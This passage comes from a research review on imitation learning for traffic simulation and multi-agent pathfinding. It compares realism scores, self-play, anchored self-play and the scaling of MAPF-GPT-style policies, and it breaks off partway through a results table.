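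Waymo revises the measurements and weights, so scores from different years are not comparable. In 2023, copying the true outcome 32 times scored 0.722, because the evaluation pools values over time and a car's speed changes during eight seconds. A higher score in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that a model is more realistic than recorded driving. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that, under the 2024 rules, CAT-K scored 0.770 and the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653. Hand-written rules can thus achieve much of CAT-K's score without any imitation.

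### Practising recovery without an expert

SMART predicts driving somewhat as a language model predicts text. It has a vocabulary of 2,048 half-second movements and predicts which one each road user will make next. Plain cloning trains it only on recorded situations, so in simulation it drifts into situations it wasn't trained on. Asking human drivers what they would do in each new situation is impractical at this scale.

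CAT-K, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the recording as a substitute for the expert. After ordinary cloning, it repeats these steps for every agent:

1. The model lists the K movements it considers most likely, with K = 32 in the main experiment.
2. The agent makes whichever of these brings it closest to its next recorded position. It usually ends up slightly off its recorded path.
3. From the new position, the method searches the whole vocabulary for the movement that would best return the agent to the path. The model trains to predict that movement.

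The choice of K matters because the recording is a useful guide only when the agent is near it. If the recorded driver turned left and the simulated car has gone straight, steering back towards the recorded path makes no sense. With K = 1, the car always takes the movement the model rates most likely and may end up far from the recording. With K equal to the vocabulary size, the car follows the recording as closely as possible and the method reduces to cloning.

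Under the 2024 rules, CAT-K raised the score of a model with 7 million parameters from 0.7591 to 0.7702, which was higher than the 0.7614 scored by a version with 102 million parameters. Part of this gain came from a better vocabulary and better settings, since a carefully tuned cloning baseline reached 0.7671. In a separate test on a model that controlled only the self-driving car, CAT-K reduced the collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2% and the off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%.

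CAT-K teaches a model to recover from its own small errors but does not correct the demonstrator's. If the recorded driver followed the car in front too closely, the method trains the model to return to following too closely. It also does not supply the missing data on how drivers respond when others deviate from the recording. If a car on the ramp yielded in the recording but edges forward in training, the car on the main road still learns to return to what its driver did when the ramp car yielded.

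### Why a high realism score does not show good driving

The score uses the recorded drivers as its standard, so its effect on bad driving depends on how common that driving is. Consider a single car at a light that has just turned red, and suppose that 10% of drivers in such scenes run it, with nothing in the scene to show which ones. A model that runs it with probability p gets about 1 − p on this measurement when the recorded driver stopped, and about p when the driver did not. Its average is

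0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p

This is highest at p = 0, so the best-scoring model drives better than the people in the data. But if 60% of drivers run the light, the average becomes 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest for a model that *always* runs it. On yes-or-no measurements like this one, the best-scoring model always does what most drivers do. It corrects faults that fewer than half of drivers commit and exaggerates those that more than half commit, instead of matching how often people commit them.

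The score can also miss bad timing. A car that waits three seconds and then crosses a junction has the same distribution of speeds as one that crosses and then waits, though their distance and collision measurements may differ.

Errors in the recordings are another problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, describe a scene in which sensor noise makes the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. Their cloned model left the road in 6.7% of simulations of this scene and scored 0.700. A safer version left the road in 0.5% of simulations but scored lower, at 0.550. After reviewing the validation data by hand, they estimated that about 6% of scenes have this problem.

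Their wider tests, under the 2024 rules, show that making a model safer can raise or lower its realism. The cloned model had a realism score of 0.724 and a collision rate of 12.4%. One way of training it further with rewards reduced collisions to 7.5% but lowered realism to 0.703, partly because the simulated futures became too similar to one another. Another reduced collisions to 9.3% and raised realism slightly, to 0.728. Simulating more futures and keeping the safer ones reduced off-road driving from 15.3% to 5.2% and raised realism to 0.758.

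*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports a larger contrast. A SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K had the highest realism score in the paper's comparison, 0.755, but collided 6.1% of the time when copies of it controlled all the cars. A policy trained mainly by self-play scored 0.725 for realism and collided 0.2% of the time.

Some entries now train on the realism score. SMART-R1 simulates a scene, calculates its score, and reinforces the behaviour if the score exceeds 0.77. *RLFTSim* (2026) also uses the score as a reward. This is sensible if the aim is to build a simulator, but it weakens the score as independent evidence, because a model can raise its score by exploiting details of the metric.

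### What more data improves

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, is the largest test of whether more recordings help. It used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction error fell steadily as they increased computing power C, following the curve aCᵇ + L∞, where b is negative and L∞ is the lowest error the curve approaches. Making the best use of ten times more computing power would require a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. The best driving models were roughly 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suspect driving needs more data because unusual situations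 are so rare.

They also tested the models as controllers in 30-second simulations, where the other cars either replayed recordings or followed imitation-trained policies. The number of failures fell along a similar curve. By contrast, earlier studies had often found that better prediction did not lead to better driving. Those studies compared models with different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale.

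However, a "failure" meant that the model caused a collision or made much less or much more progress than the human driver. A model could therefore fail by safely finding a faster way through a junction. The result shows that larger models drive more like Waymo's drivers, which is an improvement only to the extent that those drivers are good.

More data cannot fix the drivers' own faults, because an ordinary clone at best matches the average of its demonstrators. If p is that average behaviour and π is the model, the average prediction error is

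H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

where H(p) is the unpredictability of the drivers themselves. More data and larger models can shrink only the second term, so L∞ may partly reflect H(p). Baniodeh and colleagues say that it could also come from the limited dataset or from missing information about the scene.

Smaller experiments reach a plateau sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the benefits of more data for cloning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The self-play study also trained SMART models on different amounts of human driving, and its results show which errors more data corrects:

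| Human driving data | Collisions among replayed human drivers | Collisions among copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32.0% | 11.9% |
| 30 minutes | 17.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 hours | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| 30 hours | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 52 days | 4.4% | 6.1% |

From the smallest dataset to the largest, collisions with replayed drivers fell by a factor of seven, but collisions between copies of the model only halved. One explanation in the paper is that imitation never exposes the model to the variety of partners that self-play provides. PS-GAIL addressed a similar mismatch in 2018, and judging by the table, collecting more recordings is a slow way to remove it.

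### Differences between drivers

Yildirim and Fallah compared speeds and accelerations in highD and found very different behaviour in every recording. Some of that variation could come from traffic conditions rather than the drivers. Their model can represent several plausible responses to the same situation, but they list unusual drivers among the cases that imitation fails to predict.

Methods such as ILEED, which estimate each demonstrator's skill, are hard to apply to driving data. They need recordings grouped by person, and a car on a public road usually appears once, for a few seconds. Waymo's challenge also gives models only one second of movement, which is too short to show much about whether a driver is patient.

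An alternative is to give the model a separate input for driving style. Zhang and colleagues describe TrafficBots as conditioned on a destination and a "personality", and a later version scored 0.699 under the 2025 rules. CNeVA represents behaviour with hidden variables and lets users adjust separate aspects of that behaviour. It scored 0.715, well below the leaders, but this doesn't prove that control over style makes driving less realistic. The paper attributes the gap mainly to collisions and driving off the road, which it links to errors that accumulate over the eight seconds.

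Style inputs let users request cautious driving from a model trained on all kinds of drivers, but someone still has to decide which setting is good. SMART-R1 has no such input, and whether it produces cautious or less cautious driving is a matter of chance. In one simulation of a junction, a car slows for a pedestrian before turning right, and in another of the same scene, it turns quickly.

Developers can also choose their demonstrators. Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings in which one of Waymo's safety drivers was driving manually, and say they did this to ensure quality. But during the main training phase, the models also learned to predict the surrounding road users, whom nobody had selected. A short final phase then trained the models only to control the Waymo car.

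The self-play study similarly took its human data only from the self-driving car in each scene, because that car's path is "typically the highest-quality trajectory". "Quality" here could refer to measurement as much as to driving, since a car records its own position more accurately than it can track its neighbours. The study did not compare this with training on the other drivers.

No controlled driving study appears to have varied the skill of the demonstrators and then let several learned agents drive together. Such a study would train one version of a model on skilled driving and another on the same amount of unskilled driving from the same roads. It would then fill a simulator with copies of each version and compare collisions and delays instead of realism. The hard part would be labelling the drivers, because incidents are too rare to grade most people by, and a record of a near miss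 does not establish which driver caused it.

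## Do rewards and self-play repair what imitation of drivers misses?

Traffic recordings do not mark which driving was bad, but a reward that penalises crashes supplies that information. The recordings also rarely show what follows a mistake, which practice in a simulator does show. Researchers have combined rewards and simulator practice in three main ways: adding penalties to imitation, training by self-play without human data, and training by self-play while penalising departures from human driving.

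### Adding penalties to imitation

PS-GAIL rewards simulated cars for resembling the recorded drivers. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) adds penalties to that reward. Each car loses R points whenever it touches another car or is at least 10 cm off the road, and R/2 points whenever it brakes harder than 3 m/s². A smoother version starts to penalise a car when it comes within half a metre of the road edge or brakes harder than 2 m/s².

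In 20-second simulations with 100 controlled cars, the penalties reduced collisions, hard braking and driving off the road. The cars also stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds. Their lane changes and following gaps became more like those of human drivers, although no penalty covered either.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also analyse a learner that must avoid the penalised behaviour completely. It can still match the recorded drivers' occupancy if they never behave that way. Otherwise, it drops that part of their behaviour and imitates the rest. Penalties therefore correct only the faults that somebody has listed. Like PS-GAIL, their method also averages over different kinds of drivers.

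Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested the idea on a single car with far more data, from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_data[log π(a | s)]

where the second term is ordinary cloning and λ sets its weight. The reward r is never positive. It falls from 0 to −1 as the gap to the nearest vehicle shrinks from one metre to nothing, and from 0 to −2 as the car moves from one metre inside the road edge to one metre beyond it. In familiar situations, both terms guide the car. In situations unlike the recordings, it has mainly the reward to go by.

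The researchers ranked scenes by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. In the hardest 1%, BC-SAC crashed or left the road 2.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for cloning, 4.2% for adversarial imitation and 4.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Across all scenes, BC-SAC failed 2.8% of the time and adversarial imitation 2.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalties therefore helped most in difficult scenes, which are rare in the recordings.

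They also made the car more hesitant. It covered 88% of the distance the human driver did, compared with 97% for adversarial imitation. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

The other road users in these tests replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined, the car had strayed from its recorded path and a replayed road user ran into it, where a real driver might have braked.

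Many recent traffic models start with imitation and then continue training with rewards. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim train on the realism score, so their standard is still the recorded drivers. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods that take their reward from human feedback or from preferences implied by the recordings. People giving feedback can mark a common driving habit as bad, but preferences drawn from the recordings are likely to share the drivers' faults.

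### When the learner sees less than the driver did

Even an excellent driver can be a poor example for a car with different sensors. If the driver had a clear view but the car is in fog, the car should drive more slowly than the recording shows. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch in perception the imitation gap.

In the paper's maze example, the expert can see the goal and heads straight for it, while the learner sees only the nearby squares and would first have to search. The expert never searches, so cloning cannot teach the learner to search. Cloning works well if both can see the goal or if neither can until they are close.

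In driving experiments, researchers limited the car's view to a circle or cone a few metres across, added errors to its estimate of its own position, or hid other vehicles at random. They compared behavioural cloning with cloning plus a penalty of 1 for each time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. When the car could see only four metres around it, the penalty reduced the share of scenes in which it left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, but collisions stayed at about 24%. Cars trained with the penalty often braked heavily when something came into view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed smoothly.

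Grislain and colleagues argue that the imitation gap helps explain why imitation needs rewards, but their results suggest that it is only part of the explanation. Cloning collided in 22% of scenes when nothing was hidden from the car, and in 25% under the worst restriction. The unrestricted car's data, which omit the sound of a horn, for example, still differ from what a person perceives, but such differences seem unlikely to account for most of the 22%.

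### Self-play without human drivers

Self-play can produce the situations that recordings lack. In the merge game, an M trained on its rewards in the side-by-side state will learn to hold its speed, which no recording showed. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training autonomous trucks with self-play, so the method is already in commercial use.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in one world, and the same network controls them all. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

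Agents earn rewards for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes. They lose points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt movements. Each agent receives its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and others readily run red lights. An agent has access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. For testing, the researchers can set the weights to produce a careful driver.

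The resulting policy beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, which is based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. In simulated traffic made up of careful copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who drive differently from them.

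These scores do not prove that self-play is essential. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark, against Gigaflow's 93.8, for a policy trained by reinforcement learning with simple rewards on a thousandth as much experience. The two methods still needed similar total computing, because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster. *CaRL* describes self-play as complementary to its method.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size. On one benchmark in the CARLA simulator, its two policies scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Part of the gap came from unfamiliar maps and differences between the simulators' rules, but some failures exposed flaws in the reward.

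For example, the policy lost points for crossing a stop line on a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed.

Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one yielded only once. The cars had learned to coordinate without learning the rule that people follow. A designer could add a penalty for failing to yield, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to detect whether a car yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data instead.

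*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) similarly warns that when one model controls many road users, it often overfits to its own patterns of behaviour.

### Self-play anchored to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied to driving the idea that Bakhtin and colleagues used for Diplomacy. They first cloned an anchor policy τ from 30 minutes of human driving. Their agents then trained by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and a penalty for differing from the anchor. The training loss was

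(1 − λ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.06.

When copies of the anchored agent controlled every car in the 200 training scenes, 93% reached their goals and 3% collided. When one anchored agent drove among replayed human drivers in unseen scenes, it reached its goal 76% of the time and collided 15% of the time, compared with 67% and 27% for plain self-play. In the training scenes, the anchored agents also stayed about 60% closer to the recorded paths than plain self-play agents did.

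Chang and colleagues used a much stronger anchor τ, a CAT-K model that sees the whole scene. The policy they trained, π, sees only its surroundings and is about a fiftieth of the anchor's size. It receives a reward of log τ(a) for each action and a penalty of KL(π ‖ τ). The penalty had most of the effect. Adding it to the goal reward cut the distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one from 14.4 to 4.1 metres, while adding only the log τ(a) reward raised the distance to 21.1 metres.

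The two penalties have π and τ in opposite orders, which matters if the anchor contains mistakes. Suppose people yield in some situation 90% of the time and wrongly push in 10% of the time. For a policy that always yields, KL(π ‖ τ) is only 0.11, but KL(τ ‖ π) is infinite because the policy gives no probability to pushing in. Cornelisse and Vinitsky use KL(τ ‖ π), which penalizes completely removing a rare mistake more heavily.

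The newest of these studies, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, keeps their order but uses far more simulated experience, about 63 years of driving. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. With a 30-minute anchor, the rate of collisions that the controlled car caused fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. The collisions were also milder, as the share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%.

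The anchor also slowed the cars down, from an average of 3.8 seconds per scene with plain self-play to 6.4 seconds with the anchored policy. Discounted rewards encourage an agent to arrive as soon as possible, while people usually only want to arrive on time.

### The results side by side

The table compares methods within each test. Rates from different rows are not comparable because the scenes, the controlled cars and the other road users differ.

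| Test | Measure | Imitation | Imitation with penalties | Self-play, no human data | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: hardest 1% of scenes, one car among replayed traffic | Crashed or left the road | 4.2% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Grislain and colleagues: one car with an unrestricted view | Collided | 22.2% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky: unseen scenes, copies control all cars | Collided | 14.1% | – | 8.9% | 6.4% |
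| Cornelisse and Vinitsky: unseen scenes, a random car among replayed traffic | Collided | 14.4% | – | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| The same test | Reached the goal | 44% | – | 67% | 76% |
| *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*: copies control all road users | Collided | 6.1% | – | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| The same study: Waymo's car among replayed traffic | Collided | 4.4% | – | 2.7% | 2.0% |
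| The same test | Caused a collision | 1.6% | – | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| The same study | Realism score | 0.755 | – | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Chang and colleagues: copies control all cars | Realism score | 0.766 | – | 0.710 | 0.741 |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues: Waymax, one car among rule-based cars | Collided | – | – | 0.4% | – |
| Sisask and colleagues: Waymax, one car among rule-based cars | Collided | – | – | 2.2% | – |

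The amount of human data also differs within rows. In the 2026 comparison, imitation used 52 days of driving and anchored self-play used 30 minutes.

### Does the drivers' skill still matter?

The evidence that rewards make demonstrations matter less is fairly strong. Gigaflow used no demonstrators. Anchored policies can also be much better than their anchors. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's study, the cloned anchor reached its goal 44% of the time and the trained policy 76%. Chang and colleagues replaced their anchor with a tiny model that scored 0.64 for realism, and the policy trained with it scored 0.73.

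However, that experiment varied how well the anchor copied the drivers without varying how well the drivers drove. All the anchors learned from the same Waymo dataset, so a bad habit shared by its drivers would appear in every anchor.

Much of the evidence for correcting bad demonstrations has a similar weakness. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulator, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, while their anchored policy did so only 2% to 4% of the time. The drivers had not left the road that often. Much of the error probably came from estimating their pedal and steering movements from noisy position data. It is useful that the policy learned to ignore these errors, but this does not show that it would avoid copying mistakes the drivers actually made.

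Anchored self-play also kept some of the anchor's faults. Among replayed drivers, it left the road more often than plain self-play in both studies that used KL(τ ‖ π) (9.3% versus 7.0% in the earlier one and 1.4% versus 0.6% in the later one). Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that driving off the road became more common as they strengthened the penalty.

The reward penalises leaving the road, but stopping needlessly at the end of a ramp only delays arrival. If every driver in the data stops this way, the anchor will favour it, just as the anchor in the 2026 study restored a human pace. The drivers' skill therefore matters less for faults that the reward penalises, but may matter as much as before for other faults.

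### Are human data still necessary?

Recordings of human drivers are still useful for predicting what people will do. In both comparisons of realism, imitation scored highest and self-play without human data scored lowest. Gigaflow scored 0.62 in a separate test. A developer who wants realistic simulated traffic has little reason to leave the recordings out.

It is less clear whether rewards and self-play repair what imitation misses about driving safely among people. The strongest evidence for using human data comes from Cornelisse and Vinitsky, whose plain self-play agents collided three times as often among replayed drivers as among copies of themselves. The difference was largest where cars' paths crossed. In training scenes where a car's path crossed at least one other, these agents collided 40% to 65% of the time among replayed drivers.

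But those agents had only 140 million steps of experience. With 20 billion steps, agents trained by plain self-play collided 2.7% of the time among replayed drivers, less often than an imitation model trained on 52 days of data. The later study also controlled a different car in each scene, so experience may not account for the whole improvement. Even so, practice against many kinds of partners seems to replace some of the need for human data, though not all of it, because with the anchor the car still caused two thirds fewer collisions.

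None of these experiments put a learned policy on the road with people who could react to it. The main-road cars in Tartu that give way to side roads might avoid collisions with replayed drivers but still confuse real drivers in the city. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality, which would reveal such problems.

If rewards can teach a car to avoid crashes, human data is mainly useful for identifying local conventions, so it may matter more that the drivers are typical than that they are skilled. Ordinary drivers in Tartu know who gives way at a side road there. An expert from a country with different rules might teach the car the wrong rule.

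## How many agents has imitation been shown to handle?

Imitation-trained traffic models control up to 128 road users at once. In pathfinding, where simulated robots cross a grid without colliding, researchers have run imitation-trained policies with ten thousand and a million agents. These figures count agents acting at the same time, which is one of four things "scale" can mean.

The number of *distinct demonstrators* may be much smaller than the number of agents. If one program steers a thousand robots, a recording of them contains a thousand agents but one demonstrator. The 120 demonstrators in the commons game were copies of 12 agents. The *amount of data* also depends on the number and length of the recordings, so a billion recorded actions can come from small groups. The number of agents who *have to coordinate* with one another can be small too. If a million walkers are split into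 pairs, with each pair in a separate corridor, each walker has to coordinate with only one other.

### One policy for every agent

A controller that picked a joint action for 32 robots, each with five possible moves, would have to choose among 5³², or about 2 × 10²², combinations. Most learned pathfinding methods avoid this by giving every robot a copy of the same policy π(a | o), where o is a fixed-size description of the robot's surroundings. Training is ordinary behavioural cloning on the pooled moves of all the robots.

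A recording of 32 robots supplies 32 examples per step, and the network stays the same size however many robots there are. The compute needed for training therefore depends on the size of the network and the number of examples, not on how many robots the policy will later control. The compute needed to run the policy grows in proportion to the number of robots, but if each robot has its own computer, the time per decision stays the same.

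This works only if the robots are interchangeable and each robot's description includes everything that matters for its next move. In *RAILGUN*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues present what they call the first centralised learned policy for pathfinding. They explain that earlier methods stayed decentralised because the number of agents and map size vary.

### Sixteen agents in 2020

Sharing a policy solves only part of the problem for adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, because their critics take every agent's actions as input, and that input grows with each added agent. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called MA-DAAC. Its agents share much of one critic, which learns how much weight to give each of the other agents.

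The largest task Jeon and colleagues used, Rover Tower, had 8, 12 or 16 agents, half of them rovers and half towers that cannot move. The task pairs each rover at random with a tower, which has information about the destination and can send messages. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards. Jeon and colleagues scored each learned agent by (its score − random score) / (demonstrator's score − random score), so that 1 means it matches the demonstrator, and then averaged the results over the agents.

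MA-DAAC learned to imitate about equally fast with 8, 12 and 16 agents, while the earlier methods of Song and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues slowed down as the number of agents grew. Jeon and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. These policies did worse with more agents, so copying behaviour scaled better than learning rewards that could train new policies. In a separate check, they found that rewards with little correlation to the true ones could still produce expert-like behaviour, so a weak match with the true rewards may not explain the decline.

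The number of recordings also mattered much more in Rover Tower than in tasks with two or three agents, probably because the same 50 to 200 recordings cover less of a larger joint space. Each rover depends mainly on its own tower, though, so the task did not require all 16 agents to coordinate with one another.

### A billion actions from one program

In multi-agent pathfinding, each agent must get from a start cell to a goal cell on a grid, moving to a neighbouring cell or waiting at each step. Two agents may not occupy the same cell or swap places. Finding an optimal set of paths is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem, and practical programs produce good solutions that may not be optimal. One such program, LaCAM, plans for all agents at once with a full view of the map. It finds a first solution quickly and keeps improving it until time runs out.

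*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations from a planning program. *MAPF-GPT* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024) used only imitation. Its training data came from the planner LaCAM, which had 10 seconds for each of 3.75 million problems with 16, 24 or 32 agents. Removing duplicate observations and most of the steps in which agents waited at their goals left a billion pairs of observations and actions.

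Each observation covers the 11 × 11 cells around an agent and gives the distance to its goal from every free cell. It also lists the positions, goals and recent moves of up to 12 other agents in view. The same network can therefore run with any number of agents. Andreychuk and colleagues point out that how crowded the map is matters for training, not how large it is.

Tests of the policies used up to 64 agents on mazes and maps with random obstacles, 192 in a warehouse and 256 on city maps. A run succeeded only if all agents stood on their goals within a time limit. Averaged over population sizes, a medium-sized model with 6 million parameters solved 98% of the random maps, 94% of the warehouse problems, 82% of the city maps and 75% of the mazes. The largest model, with 85 million parameters, beat two earlier learned methods on mazes and random maps. In the warehouse, one of those methods,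 SCRIMP, did better with more than 128 agents, possibly because it lets agents choose again when their moves conflict.

The clearest comparison with the demonstrator comes from puzzles on 5 × 5 maps, where agents have to back into side pockets to let one another pass. The cost is the total number of steps until every agent reaches its goal:

| Agents | Success, largest MAPF-GPT | Cost, largest MAPF-GPT | Cost, LaCAM | Ratio |
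|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 11.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 99% | 27.9 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 99% | 66.3 | 33.1 | 2.0 |

With four agents, the clone takes twice as many steps as the program it copies. The 11 × 11 view covers the whole puzzle, so missing information cannot explain the gap. Imperfect copying explains some of it, since the medium-sized model took even more steps (101). Another likely cause is that LaCAM decides for all the agents which ones give way, while the cloned agents sample their moves independently, like the cloned walkers in the corridor.

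The clone sometimes beat LaCAM on random maps, though rarely. This is possible because LaCAM's solutions after 10 seconds need not be optimal.

### Corrections where the policy does worst

Like other cloned policies, MAPF-GPT drifts into situations that its demonstrator avoided. The demonstrator here is a program, so researchers can ask it what to do in any of them. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, use this to improve the smallest model, which has 2 million parameters. Their method, MAPF-GPT-DDG, repeats these steps:

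1. The current policy attempts a new problem with 32 agents.
2. LaCAM starts from every 16th state of that attempt and takes two seconds to estimate the remaining cost.
3. This cost should fall as the agents approach their goals. The method finds the interval over which it rises most.
4. If the rise is more than three steps, LaCAM goes back to the start of the interval and spends 10 seconds on a better solution. The first 32 steps of that solution become training data.
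5. After collecting 409,600 new pairs, the policy trains on a mixture of one quarter corrections and three quarters original data.

Suppose the estimated numbers of remaining steps are 700, 520, 560 and 300. The policy made things worse when the estimate rose from 520 to 560, so LaCAM takes over from the state with 520 steps to go. Each correction supplies 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, so one cycle needs 400 corrections.

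In DAgger, a standard method for learning from an expert that can be queried, the expert supplies an action for every state the learner visits. In this experiment, it worked less well than continuing to train on the original data. Andreychuk and colleagues suggest that clearing a jam takes a whole sequence of correct moves, while DAgger records only the first. However, DAgger's expert had two seconds per problem instead of 10, to keep the total computing time similar, so weaker demonstrations may also have contributed to the result.

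Well-chosen corrections evidently helped more than additional ordinary recordings. The corrected small model clearly outperformed the 85-million-parameter model on mazes and in the warehouse, and matched it on random and city maps. Its solution costs were similar or slightly lower, and the correction stage took about a third of the computing time the large model needed.

### The run with a million agents

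The same researchers then ran MAPF-GPT-DDG on an empty 2,048 × 2,048 map, with every goal within 64 cells of its agent's start. With up to 524,288 agents, every agent reached its goal. With 1,048,576 agents, 99.9% had arrived after 512 steps but roughly a thousand had not, so the run counts as a failure under the rule used in the smaller tests.

Each decision took about 163 microseconds at every population size. For a million agents, that adds up to almost three minutes per step and just over 24 hours for the run. The paper does not report how the solution cost compares with LaCAM's at this size.

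The crowd was fairly dense, with agents on a quarter of the cells, but there were no walls, and each agent took at most 12 others into account. An agent that travels 64 cells has little effect on one that starts a thousand cells away, so the test resembles many local crowds placed side by side. It shows that a policy trained with 32 agents keeps working when the crowd extends far beyond each agent's view, but not that a million agents can carry out a shared plan.

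### Success by population size

A newer model adds communication. In LC-MAPF, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, let nearby agents exchange messages four times before each move. The demonstrations contain no messages. Training shapes them only through their effect on how well the agents predict the demonstrator's moves. LC-MAPF's success rate matched or exceeded those of MAPF-GPT and MAPF-GPT-DDG in every test without outside help in resolving collisions:

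| Agents | Success, random maps | Success, mazes | Success, warehouse | Collisions per warehouse run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 48 | 100% | 98% | – | – |
| 64 | 98% | 87% | 100% | 25 |
| 128 | – | – | 100% | 227 |
| 192 | – | – | 94% | 1,175 |

The simulator turns a move that would cause a collision into a wait, so these collisions only delay the agents. When the number of agents grows sixfold, from 32 to 192, the number of collisions grows more than 200-fold, but the success rate barely changes. Success rates alone therefore don't reflect most of the growing difficulty. In a real warehouse, something outside the policy would have to stop the robots from crashing.

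LC-MAPF's solutions also have a higher cost than the solver's. On mazes, their average cost was 1.40 times LaCAM's, compared with 1.42 times for the largest MAPF-GPT model. The median ratio was 1.30, slightly worse than MAPF-GPT's 1.24.

Vyaltsev and colleagues also tested LC-MAPF on 256 × 256 maps. With obstacles on up to 20% of the cells, it brought 5,000 agents to their goals in at most 559 steps. With obstacles on 30%, it solved the problem for 1,000 agents but not for 2,000 or more, even in 2,048 steps. Two thousand agents occupy about 4% of the free cells on such a map, compared with 25% in the million-agent run. Narrow passages force agents to coordinate, so the number of agents a method can handle is hard to interpret without a description of the map.

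The methods can rank differently when a separate program resolves collisions. One such program, CS-PIBT, gives the agents priorities and finds a set of moves without conflicts, following the policy's preferences where possible. With CS-PIBT, the largest MAPF-GPT model had the highest success rate on random maps. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple imitation with CS-PIBT outperforms large-scale imitation, which is another reason not to treat the amount of data as a measure of ability.

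### Ten thousand robots

Warehouse robots get a new goal each time they reach one, so the usual measure is throughput, the number of goals reached per step. In *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a method called SILLM with 600 agents on small versions of six maps and tested it with 10,000 agents on the full maps.

SILLM also learns from a search program. The current policy plans 15 steps ahead for all agents. The program then repeatedly picks a small group of agents, replans their paths and keeps any improvement. After 5,000 attempts, the first move on each path becomes a training example. A better policy gives the search a better starting point, so the demonstrations can improve along with the policy. When the trained policy runs, a version of CS-PIBT resolves collisions.

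Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, reran SILLM on the same maps. The table also includes WPPL, the competition-winning solver whose central search SILLM imitates, and Choe's own policy, which uses no demonstrations:

| Goals per step, 10,000 agents | Warehouse | Sorting centre | Berlin | Paris | Random, 10% obstacles | Random, 20% obstacles |
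|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPPL | 42.8 | 44.3 | 19.9 | 22.2 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
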